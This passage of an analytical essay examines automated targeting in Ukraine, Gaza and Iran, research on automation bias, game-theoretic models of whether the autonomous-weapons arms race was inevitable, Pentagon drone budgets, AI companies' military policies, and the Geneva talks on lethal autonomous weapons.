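Armed forces have already automated parts of targeting in real wars, which raises the question of whether people still choose whom to attack and have enough time to do so. In Ukraine, the automation is mostly aboard drones that steer themselves into a target, and some may also find the target themselves. In Gaza and Iran, Israel and the United States used decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets to people. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, however fast it works, because a person has to approve each attack. But if the approval takes a few seconds and involves no real check, the distinction may make little practical difference.

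### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

Most small attack drones in Ukraine began as remote-controlled aircraft. They are called first-person-view (FPV) drones because the pilot steers by radio while watching the view from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with noise on the same frequencies. If the jammer is near the target, its advantage grows as the drone approaches, because in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. When the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the noise reaches the drone (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands. The pilot is therefore likely to lose control just before impact.

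One remedy for jamming is to trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, since radio noise cannot disrupt a signal sent through a cable. Another is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies had trouble applying machine learning to drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of cables instead.

Self-steering drones then also spread. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a vehicle on the screen and locks onto it. From then until impact, a small computer on the drone compares each new picture with earlier ones, works out how far the vehicle has drifted from the aiming point and adjusts the motors to correct for it. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes drones that fly the last few hundred metres this way. One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, takes over for the final 400 to 500 metres,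 according to RBC-Ukraine.

The pilot still chooses the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons by the usual definition. They resemble the Zaunkönig torpedo, which steered itself towards a ship that the submarine's crew had picked. But a pilot who loses the link to the drone cannot call off the attack if, for example, the target is a van that pulls up beside a bus. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, and a van driving at 50 km/h travels 250 metres in that time.

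Drone makers adopted this guidance mainly to hit more targets, not to save the pilot's reaction time. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from about 10–20% to 70–80%. It estimates that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. This fits the reported rates, since an attacker needs on average about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate (1 ÷ 0.12) and between one and two at 75%. However, manufacturers have an obvious interest in such figures.

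The software also makes mistakes. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting that his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against vehicles on rough ground. In a Ukrainian government trial in 2026, drones from seven companies had to lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, but passing required only two hits in three attempts. A drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing such a test.

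### Drones that look for a target

Locking on by hand is harder when the target is 200 km away, because the operator may lose contact with the drone before the target comes into view. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI targeting spread among short-range drones in 2025 and in 2026 reached the larger "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply lines. One of these larger drones is the Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy.

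Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's account of such an attack. An operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, where the onboard computer takes over. The computer works out the drone's position without satellite navigation by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* adds that a lost drone can recover its position from a pattern such as a crossroads. The software then searches the video for military equipment, marks a target and steers the drone into a dive. The ministry says the software can tell real vehicles from decoys by their shape, surface and heat. Russian troops have tried to confuse it by painting zebra stripes on their vehicles.

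On this account, the operator chooses an area and the software selects a vehicle within it. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence-intelligence company, described the Hornet similarly. He said Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards "a rough target area" more than 100 miles away, and AI directs them onto Russian targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Used this way, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon if nobody confirms the vehicle before the dive.

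Yet Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". Both accounts could be true if the human decision is the order to launch. They could also both be true if operators approve targets by video while the link works and leave the choice to the drone only when the link fails. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the target area, where it can search alone if it loses contact. He thinks full autonomy over 200 km would be too risky, because an error on the way could endanger civilians or friendly troops. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the present stage "task-level autonomy".

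Outsiders usually cannot tell which arrangement applied to a particular attack. Anews makes this point about military systems in general, and the same is true of the reported use of a Kargu-2 drone in Libya.

The scale of AI-enhanced drone use is also uncertain. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to CSIS. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the defence minister claimed 819,737 successful strikes by drones of all kinds for 2025. In 2026 the ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January, but without the starting number it is unclear how many strikes that represents.

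The most specific figure comes from *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). An unnamed defence source told Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones fly to their targets by themselves on pre-programmed routes. This does not confirm the claim about AI targeting, because a drone that follows a pre-programmed route to fixed coordinates does not select its target.

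Russia has its own AI-equipped drones, including Molniyas used against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans used against Kyiv, according to the analyst Rob Lee in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Lee adds that automatic target recognition still makes many errors, which is particularly dangerous over a city.

Human reaction time matters much more when the target is another drone. The jet-powered Geran-4 flies at 500 to 600 km/h and can cover 10 km in a minute. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports a combat trial of an interceptor that automates most of the work of shooting down such drones. The operator still selects the target, with one click, and the interceptor then flies towards it, using AI to recognise and follow it at close range. A mistake is less likely to kill anyone than in an attack on a road, provided the object really is a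 drone.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

Lavender is an Israeli program that marks people as suspected militants. On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its sister publication Local Call described its use in Gaza, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, as The Conversation notes. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Fortune (2024) reports that the army had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

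The sources said officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check its reasons or the underlying intelligence. In the extract that Longreads (2024) published, one source says people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. According to Common Dreams, the same source, identified only as B., also said checking a target took "just a few seconds". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) relays +972's claim that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, for instance because someone shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone number. Checking that the target is a man would catch hardly any of these errors.

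The Israeli military replied that Lavender's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

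These accounts disagree about the reviewing officers, but in both, people made the important choice. If commanders decide in advance that a certain confidence score is enough, the officer who reviews each name has little left to decide, even if the review lasts 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds.

Lavender's speed did not force officers to review its names quickly. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or roughly one day for 20 officers working ten hours each. At 20 minutes per name, the same officers would need about two months. Unlike a ship's crew facing a missile, an army with a list of names can take longer if it is willing to attack fewer people in the meantime. Although a suspect's location may change within the hour, officers can check whether he is a militant before they know where he is.

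### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States used decision-support software in its war alongside Israel against Iran in 2026. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to identify possible targets. Citing a March 2026 Bloomberg article, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, "reportedly" used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They say such software was a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

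The details remain unconfirmed. Kahn and colleagues give no daily rate of strikes and do not say how many of the targets Maven proposed. An air force with enough aircraft and a target list prepared before the war might strike thousands of places quickly without Maven. Getting information to a general in minutes also does not show how long the general spent considering it.

Maven's use before the war is better documented. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They describe this as a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but their figures compare staff numbers. Such a large reduction in staff also leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

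### How often people follow a wrong machine

Whether the remaining people would notice depends partly on automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this bias in 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

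In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct. Participants received no advice in one-ninth of the conditions.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. People who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice: those who failed every practice round did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18%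 for those with a perfect score.

Changing an answer after advice is not always a sign of bias, because the advice may be right. Kahn and colleagues therefore separated right advice from wrong when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

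The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Both percentages are low partly because the totals include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft in practice (77% correct against 52%), but the gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for that.

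Both groups seemed much more prone to the opposite error, algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct advice. It appeared in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the roughly 524 expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). So some of the apparent rejections may have been correct answers that the AI had agreed with.

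The results suggest that training can help, but they provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure. In the nine-country study, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the harder rounds always came last, so the effect of time alone is unknown. The experiments also did not test whether people miss a danger when the machine gives no warning. A cadet doing a 12-minute survey for a small course bonus is in a very different position from an officer approving air strikes at the end of a long shift.

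### Authority without a real choice

Even an officer with no automation bias may have good reason to defer to a machine when time is short. Suppose that 10% of a program's targets are wrong. In a few seconds, an officer can spot half of the wrong ones but also mistakenly doubts 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 targets, the officer will doubt 50 that are wrong and 90 that are right. When the officer disagrees with the program, the chance that the target really is wrong is only

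50 / (50 + 90) ≈ 36%.

The program is still more likely to be right, and an officer who knows this has little reason to object. If a longer check catches 95% of the wrong targets and casts doubt on only 1% of the correct ones, the officer will doubt 95 wrong targets and 9 correct ones, and an objection will be justified about 91% of the time. The officer has the same formal authority in both cases, but in the first has too little information to use it well.

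A 36% chance of bombing the wrong person may still be far too high. That depends on how bad a mistaken killing would be, but an officer with only seconds to decide will probably apply a rule that somebody else wrote. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell soldiers to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, training individuals to resist automation bias will not fix the problem, because the fault is organisational.

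Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the missile alarm in 1983, had more information than a reviewer who sees only a name and a score. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre recounts that Petrov distrusted the newly deployed warning system and thought it made no sense for the United States to attack with only five missiles. Petrov also called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. Even so, he later put the odds of a real attack at about even. The reviewer has no second source to check, and an FPV pilot who has lost the radio link could not stop the drone even with perfect information.

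### Who set the pace of the fighting

None of these wars has produced a known flash war. In Gaza and Iran, the software helped people choose targets and did not respond automatically to enemy fire. The drones in Ukraine do not form opposing swarms. CSIS found that swarming was still limited to small experiments, and Scharre described the drones there as mostly remote-controlled and not working together. Interceptors come closest to combat between machines, but when one destroys a Geran, the Geran does not fire back at the people who launched the interceptor.

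In the war in Ukraine, political leaders have decided on the large increases in attacks, at an ordinary political pace. In August 2026 President Zelensky called for Ukraine to raise the number of long-range drones it sends against Russia from more than 300 a day to 1,000, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. That would roughly triple the number, a far bigger step than the 10% increases in the imagined exchange over the strait, but factories and crews need time to carry it out. Russia plans to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027. Lee also thinks the risk of harming foreign diplomats deters Moscow less than it did, a change that targeting software did not cause.

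Faster targeting can still make a war more violent without taking the decision away from leaders. An army that can find only ten targets a day cannot attack a hundred, even if its government wants to. Once software removes that limit, only policy, ammunition and the number of aircraft limit the attacks. The Conversation reports that an Israeli intelligence officer told the Guardian that Lavender "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes. This is plausible, but after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 the army had also widened the range of people it was willing to target. Separating the two causes would require a comparison with a similar campaign that had the same rules but slower targeting.

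Faster targeting may also leave less time for diplomacy, even if people approve every strike. Suppose an air force plans to attack 3,000 targets and a mediator needs a week to arrange a ceasefire. At 100 targets a day, more than three-quarters of the targets would remain after a week. At 1,000 a day, the air force would finish in three days. The attacking government could stop at any point, but its opponent would have only those three days to decide whether to negotiate, endure the attacks or retaliate.

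## Whether the arms race was inevitable

The drones and targeting programs in these wars came into use within about a decade of the 2015 letter, so there is now enough history to check its forecasts. The signatories wrote that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead, but they thought a ban could prevent one. The table rates each outcome they expected from the race, as of late 2026. It covers only weapons that select their own targets, not remotely piloted drones, and omits the defensive guns that the letter exempted.

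| Forecast | Grade | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible within years | Borne out | Proof that such a weapon has picked out people as well as vehicles |
| Cheap and mass-produced | Partly borne out | A confirmed count of drones that chose their own targets |
| Taken up by all significant military powers | Partly borne out | Evidence about China, among others |
| On the black market and in the hands of terrorists and warlords | Not seen | A confirmed sale or attack |
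| Used for assassination or ethnic killing | Not seen | A confirmed case |

### What exists and what it costs

Ukraine's Hornet drone is an autonomous weapon when nobody confirms its target, and it arrived well within the letter's forecast of "years, not decades". The letter's example, a quadcopter that hunts people, was more ambitious. The Turkish company STM advertises that its Kargu-2 quadcopter uses machine learning against vehicles and people, according to a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. STM's advertising is weak evidence of what the Kargu-2 can do in combat.

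Small attack drones have become cheap. The Pentagon plans to buy about 340,000 of them over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Many of these may be remotely piloted, but autonomy need not add much to the price. Altmann and Sauer noted in 2017 that lidar, the laser sensor self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

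The best evidence of mass production is the unconfirmed figure of more than 10,000 Hornets used in three months. Even if every one of them chose its own target, they would still be far less common than Kalashnikovs. There are tens of millions of Kalashnikovs, and making ten million Hornets at 40,000 a year would take 250 years.

Several military powers have such weapons or come close. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s, Turkey makes the Kargu-2, an American company makes the Hornet, and Russia has drones with automatic target recognition. The largest gap in the evidence concerns China, because the assessment that its weapons lacked meaningful autonomy dates from 2024.

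### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that autonomous weapons have attacked people comes from a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts, which Rešlová also reprints in part. The panel described an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020, in which forces of the UN-backed Government of National Accord drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous systems were programmed so they could attack without a data link to an operator.

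The "or" in this wording means that remotely piloted aircraft could have made all the attacks. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one that day. The panel reported "significant casualties" directly after describing the defeat of Haftar's air-defence systems, so it may have meant the losses of those units. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

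The experts The Verge interviewed disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know" whether it did. He added that the battle also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) is rightly cautious, stating that autonomous weapons "may" have seen their first combat use in Libya. On this evidence, we don't know whether an autonomous weapon attacked people there.

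Better evidence may never appear. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn said. Investigators cannot tell the two apart from witnesses and wreckage unless they also recover the software's records or talk to the operators.

### Militias and assassins

Libya is also the closest match to the letter's forecast about warlords, since the weapon appeared in a civil war there within five years of the letter. But according to the UN panel, Turkey had introduced the advanced weapons, and a UN-backed government used them. On that account, the weapons spread because a state armed its ally, which is a much older route than the black market.

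There is no confirmed case of a terrorist group or militia using a weapon that selected its own targets. Many such groups fly drones, but with human pilots. Altmann and Sauer expected that second- or third-tier states, and perhaps non-state groups, could assemble crude autonomous weapons from technology available in 2017. They may have been right that this was technically possible, but a militia with enough willing pilots for its drones gains little from software that hits the wrong people, at least until its enemy starts jamming the drones' control signals. Kallenborn's point applies here too, because an autonomous attack by a militia might look like a piloted one.

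The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons were "ideal" for tasks such as assassination and ethnic killing, which is a claim about suitability rather than a prediction. Israel's Lavender program marked individuals for killing, but people approved the strikes, which used ordinary weapons.

Russell and the Future of Life Institute dramatised these fears in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of tiny killer drones. Scharre replied to its makers in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), observing that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because politics and institutions matter as much as engineering. The record so far fits his point, since the signatories were largely right about what engineers could build, but their predictions about who would misuse it have not yet come true.

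### Two games

Whether the race was inevitable depends on what each state gains by building weapons when its rival does not. Suppose two states each choose to build autonomous weapons or hold back. The table gives one state's payoff for each outcome in two games. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| The state builds and its rival holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
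| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| The state holds back and its rival builds | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by building whatever it expects its rival to do. Building gives it a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Neither has to push ahead first for this to happen, and trust doesn't prevent it, because a state that fully trusts its rival to hold back still gains by building.

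In the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan, the only difference is that building alone is worth 2.5, because the weapons are dangerous to the state that builds them. A state now does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (3 against 2.5), but it still does better by building if it expects its rival to build (2 against 1). Restraint can last as long as each side trusts the other, but one state's programme is enough to start a race, and then neither side gains by stopping alone.

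The letter claims that a race was preventable beforehand but inevitable once a major power pushed ahead. Those two claims fit only the stag hunt, since in the prisoner's dilemma the race is never preventable. The signatories could fairly answer that a ban would come with penalties, but penalties change the game. A penalty of 1.5 for building alone reduces that payoff from 4 to 2.5, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

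How much trust restraint needs is easy to calculate. If *q* is the chance that the rival will build, holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q* on average and building is worth 2.5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. Holding back is better when

3 − 2*q* > 2.5 − 0.5*q*, or *q* < 1/3.

A state can therefore tolerate a fair amount of doubt about one rival, but this is harder with several. If it has five rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of building, the chance that at least one builds is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If a single builder is enough to make holding back a mistake, the state will build, even though it thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back. This helps to explain why the signatories worried about "any" major power.

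### Which game states are playing

The argument for seeing the race as a stag hunt is that autonomous weapons also endanger their owner. The weapons may spread to its enemies, attack its own troops or start a war it did not want. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) similarly argues that competition over AI in general is not clearly an arms race if going fast is bad even for the one who does it.

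Armed forces may not weigh the dangers so heavily. Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), points out that accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020, and that armed forces treat such losses as part of the job. A general who thinks this way might lower the value of building alone from 4 to 3.5, which would still leave a prisoner's dilemma. The dangers that could lower that value below 3 are mostly political, such as an unwanted war, and they fall on people outside the armed forces.

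Robert Work's position on delegating lethal decisions to machines suggests a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back unless others build. He opposed such delegation with few exceptions, but Altmann and Sauer quote him as conceding that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" would force the Pentagon to decide how to compete. However, a government in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same, even though it would gain by building whatever others did.

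Ukraine's behaviour looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. Its forces adopted self-guiding drones because jamming kept cutting the pilots' links, and those drones would have been worth having whether or not Russia built any. A country fighting for survival gives little weight to the long-term dangers of spreading a technology. Two powers at peace might therefore be in a stag hunt until one goes to war, which changes the payoffs. If so, the signatories were wrong about what would start the race. They expected it to be a major power's peacetime programme, but the strongest push came from the needs of a smaller country under invasion, using parts from the civilian market.

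A state can also start an arms race because it wrongly believes its rival has already begun. Scharre notes that fear of French work on poison gas partly drove Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War. Gas increased the suffering on both sides and gave neither a significant military advantage.

None of this proves that the race was inevitable. Governments never agreed to the ban that the signatories wanted, so its effect can't be observed. Autonomous weapons spread without a ban, as the signatories predicted, but the same thing would have happened if the ban had been hopeless from the start.

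### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre opens *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* by quoting the 2015 letter, and he denies that there is an AI arms race. He cites Heather Roff's view that the phrase "AI arms race" "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. This is a good objection to the phrase, which the signatories used, but it has less force against their main concern, which was autonomous weapons.

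Scharre's other objection is that military spending on AI is too small to fit the definition of an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, caused by their rivalry. Normal growth was 4–5% a year after inflation, while growth in a race exceeded 10% and could reach 20–25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, he put AI at about 1% of American military spending and said this wasn't even a priority.

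For fiscal 2026, the first year in which autonomy had its own section of the budget, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone defences, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. For fiscal 2027, it requested $74.2 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, according to the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026). That is about four and a half times the two earlier figures combined and nearly 5% of the whole request. Funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. This appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

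Much of this money would not buy autonomous weapons. The department puts $20.6 billion of it under "autonomous and remotely operated systems" without separating the two. ExecutiveGov's breakdown of the other $53.6 billion includes $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy".

Congress had not approved the request by late November. All but $1 billion of the working group's money depended on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through this procedure. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House's budget resolution proposed $60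 billion, mostly for munitions and the costs of current conflicts. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, the larger bill had no prospect of passing before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, about 0.6% of a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion.

Whether the United States is racing by Wallace's test depends largely on one stalled bill. The full request of $1.5 trillion is 42% more than the previous year's budget, far above his threshold. That puts the previous budget at about $1.06 trillion, so the Senate's $1.07 trillion would be almost no increase, though the totals may not cover exactly the same items. Wallace also required abnormal growth in a second state, and China does not publish its spending on autonomous weapons.

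But spending is a poor test of a race in cheap weapons. The plan to buy 340,000 drones costs half a billion dollars a year, about 0.05% of a $1.06 trillion budget. Buying ten times as many would hardly change the total. Scharre mentions that scholars also look for rapid growth in military forces, which would be a better test of the letter's forecast. Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones has grown quickly since 2024, but that growth came from a war already under way, and nobody has comparable counts for rivals at peace.

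Scharre's disagreement with the signatories is narrower than his title suggests. He thinks states face a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond. That is very close to the reason Russell gave for a treaty. Whether the situation is called an arms race still matters because leaders act on the term. Haydn Belfield and a co-author warn in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that exaggerated fears of a race can lead a state into a build-up that does not suit its situation. In the stag hunt, a government that wrongly believes the race has begun will build, which gives its rival a real reason to follow.

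### A race in reaction time

Scharre accepts that one kind of race is possible, an "arms race in speed." If one state automates its forces so that they react faster, its rivals have to automate too or fall behind. He compares this to evolution, in which predators and prey each become faster without either gaining on the other. Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines make decisions faster, "even if they're bad."

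A race in reaction time differs from a race in numbers in what both sides lose. Suppose two rival swarms each have 100 drones and take 60 seconds to return fire because an officer has to approve it. If both sides double their swarms to 200, the balance between them is unchanged and each has paid for another 100 drones, but the officers still have 60 seconds to decide. If instead one side cuts its delay to 10 seconds and the other follows, the balance is again unchanged and neither has spent much, but the officers on both sides now have only 10 seconds.

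A race in reaction time is also harder to see than a buildup of weapons. Satellites can photograph hangars, and analysts can read budgets, but the delay before a swarm fires depends on software and orders that a government can change overnight. A rival that can't observe the delay may assume it is very short and reduce its own.

A race to react faster has an end, because a delay cannot fall below zero and the gains shrink as it gets shorter. Against a missile that takes ten seconds to arrive, cutting the delay from 12 seconds to 2 could save a swarm, while cutting it from 2 seconds to 1 would rarely matter. But people lose the ability to intervene long before the race ends. The letter's argument about arms racing is connected to the fear of a flash war, since states competing to react first would build the forces that a flash war requires.

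There is little evidence yet of a race in reaction time outside missile defence. Ukraine added autonomy to its attack drones mainly because of jamming, not to make them react faster. The contest between jet-powered Gerans and automated interceptors comes closer to one, because faster targets leave the interceptor's operator less time. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as saying of military AI that "speed wins", but he was referring to how quickly the armed forces adopt it. He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

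That kind of hurry has its own dangers. Scharre describes how schedule pressure led the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a rival. An untested swarm could also kill people on the other side, and their government might not believe it was an accident.

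### Whether AI researchers stayed out

The signatories also claimed that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons. Researchers' willingness matters more than in earlier arms races because armed forces now depend on commercial technology. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the Pentagon's share of the world's research and development spending fell from 36% in 1960 to about 3%. If AI companies refused to help, the Pentagon would struggle to replace them.

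In 2018, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google pledged not to design AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter against an arms race, was one of two executives who announced the change, and they argued that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. Dropping the pledge does not mean that Google has built a weapon, but citing international competition to explain the change is close to what the stag hunt predicts once players no longer trust each other.

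In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US defence department use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department was already a customer and wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. In response, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic challenged him in court. At about the same time, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and said that the terms kept humans responsible for the use of force.

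Anthropic's refusal does not quite match the letter's comparison with biologists who want nothing to do with biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. He also offered to help with research on their reliability. A company that objects on those grounds could drop its objection when the models improve.

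Company policies are also an imperfect guide to what researchers want, since executives set them and employees may disagree, as Google's did in 2018. The thousands of researchers who signed the letter were self-selected, so their signatures don't show what the rest of the field thought. Even if the claim about most researchers is true, as it may well be, the remaining minority could be large enough to build weapons. If 95% of 100,000 AI engineers refused to work on them, the other 5,000 would be plenty for a weapons programme.

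## Treaties and safeguards against machine-speed escalation

Even if most AI researchers refused to build weapons, the weapons already in service would react faster than people can. In the imagined crisis over the strait, software had a split second to interpret a swerve, the fighting lasted two minutes, and the first reports took fifteen minutes to reach the capitals. A safeguard could prevent the first shot, slow the exchange, or give the governments longer to respond afterwards. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but mostly to protect civilians rather than to prevent escalation.

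### The Geneva talks up to 2025

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference set up a formal expert group. At the next review conference, in 2021, governments promised to "intensify" their efforts, but the ICRC (2021) called the conference's decisions missed opportunities.

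In 2023 states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or just a declaration, so states that opposed a treaty could still help to draft the elements. By September 2025, 42 states wanted to start negotiating from the group's draft. Two months later, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution that called for the elements to be finished "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

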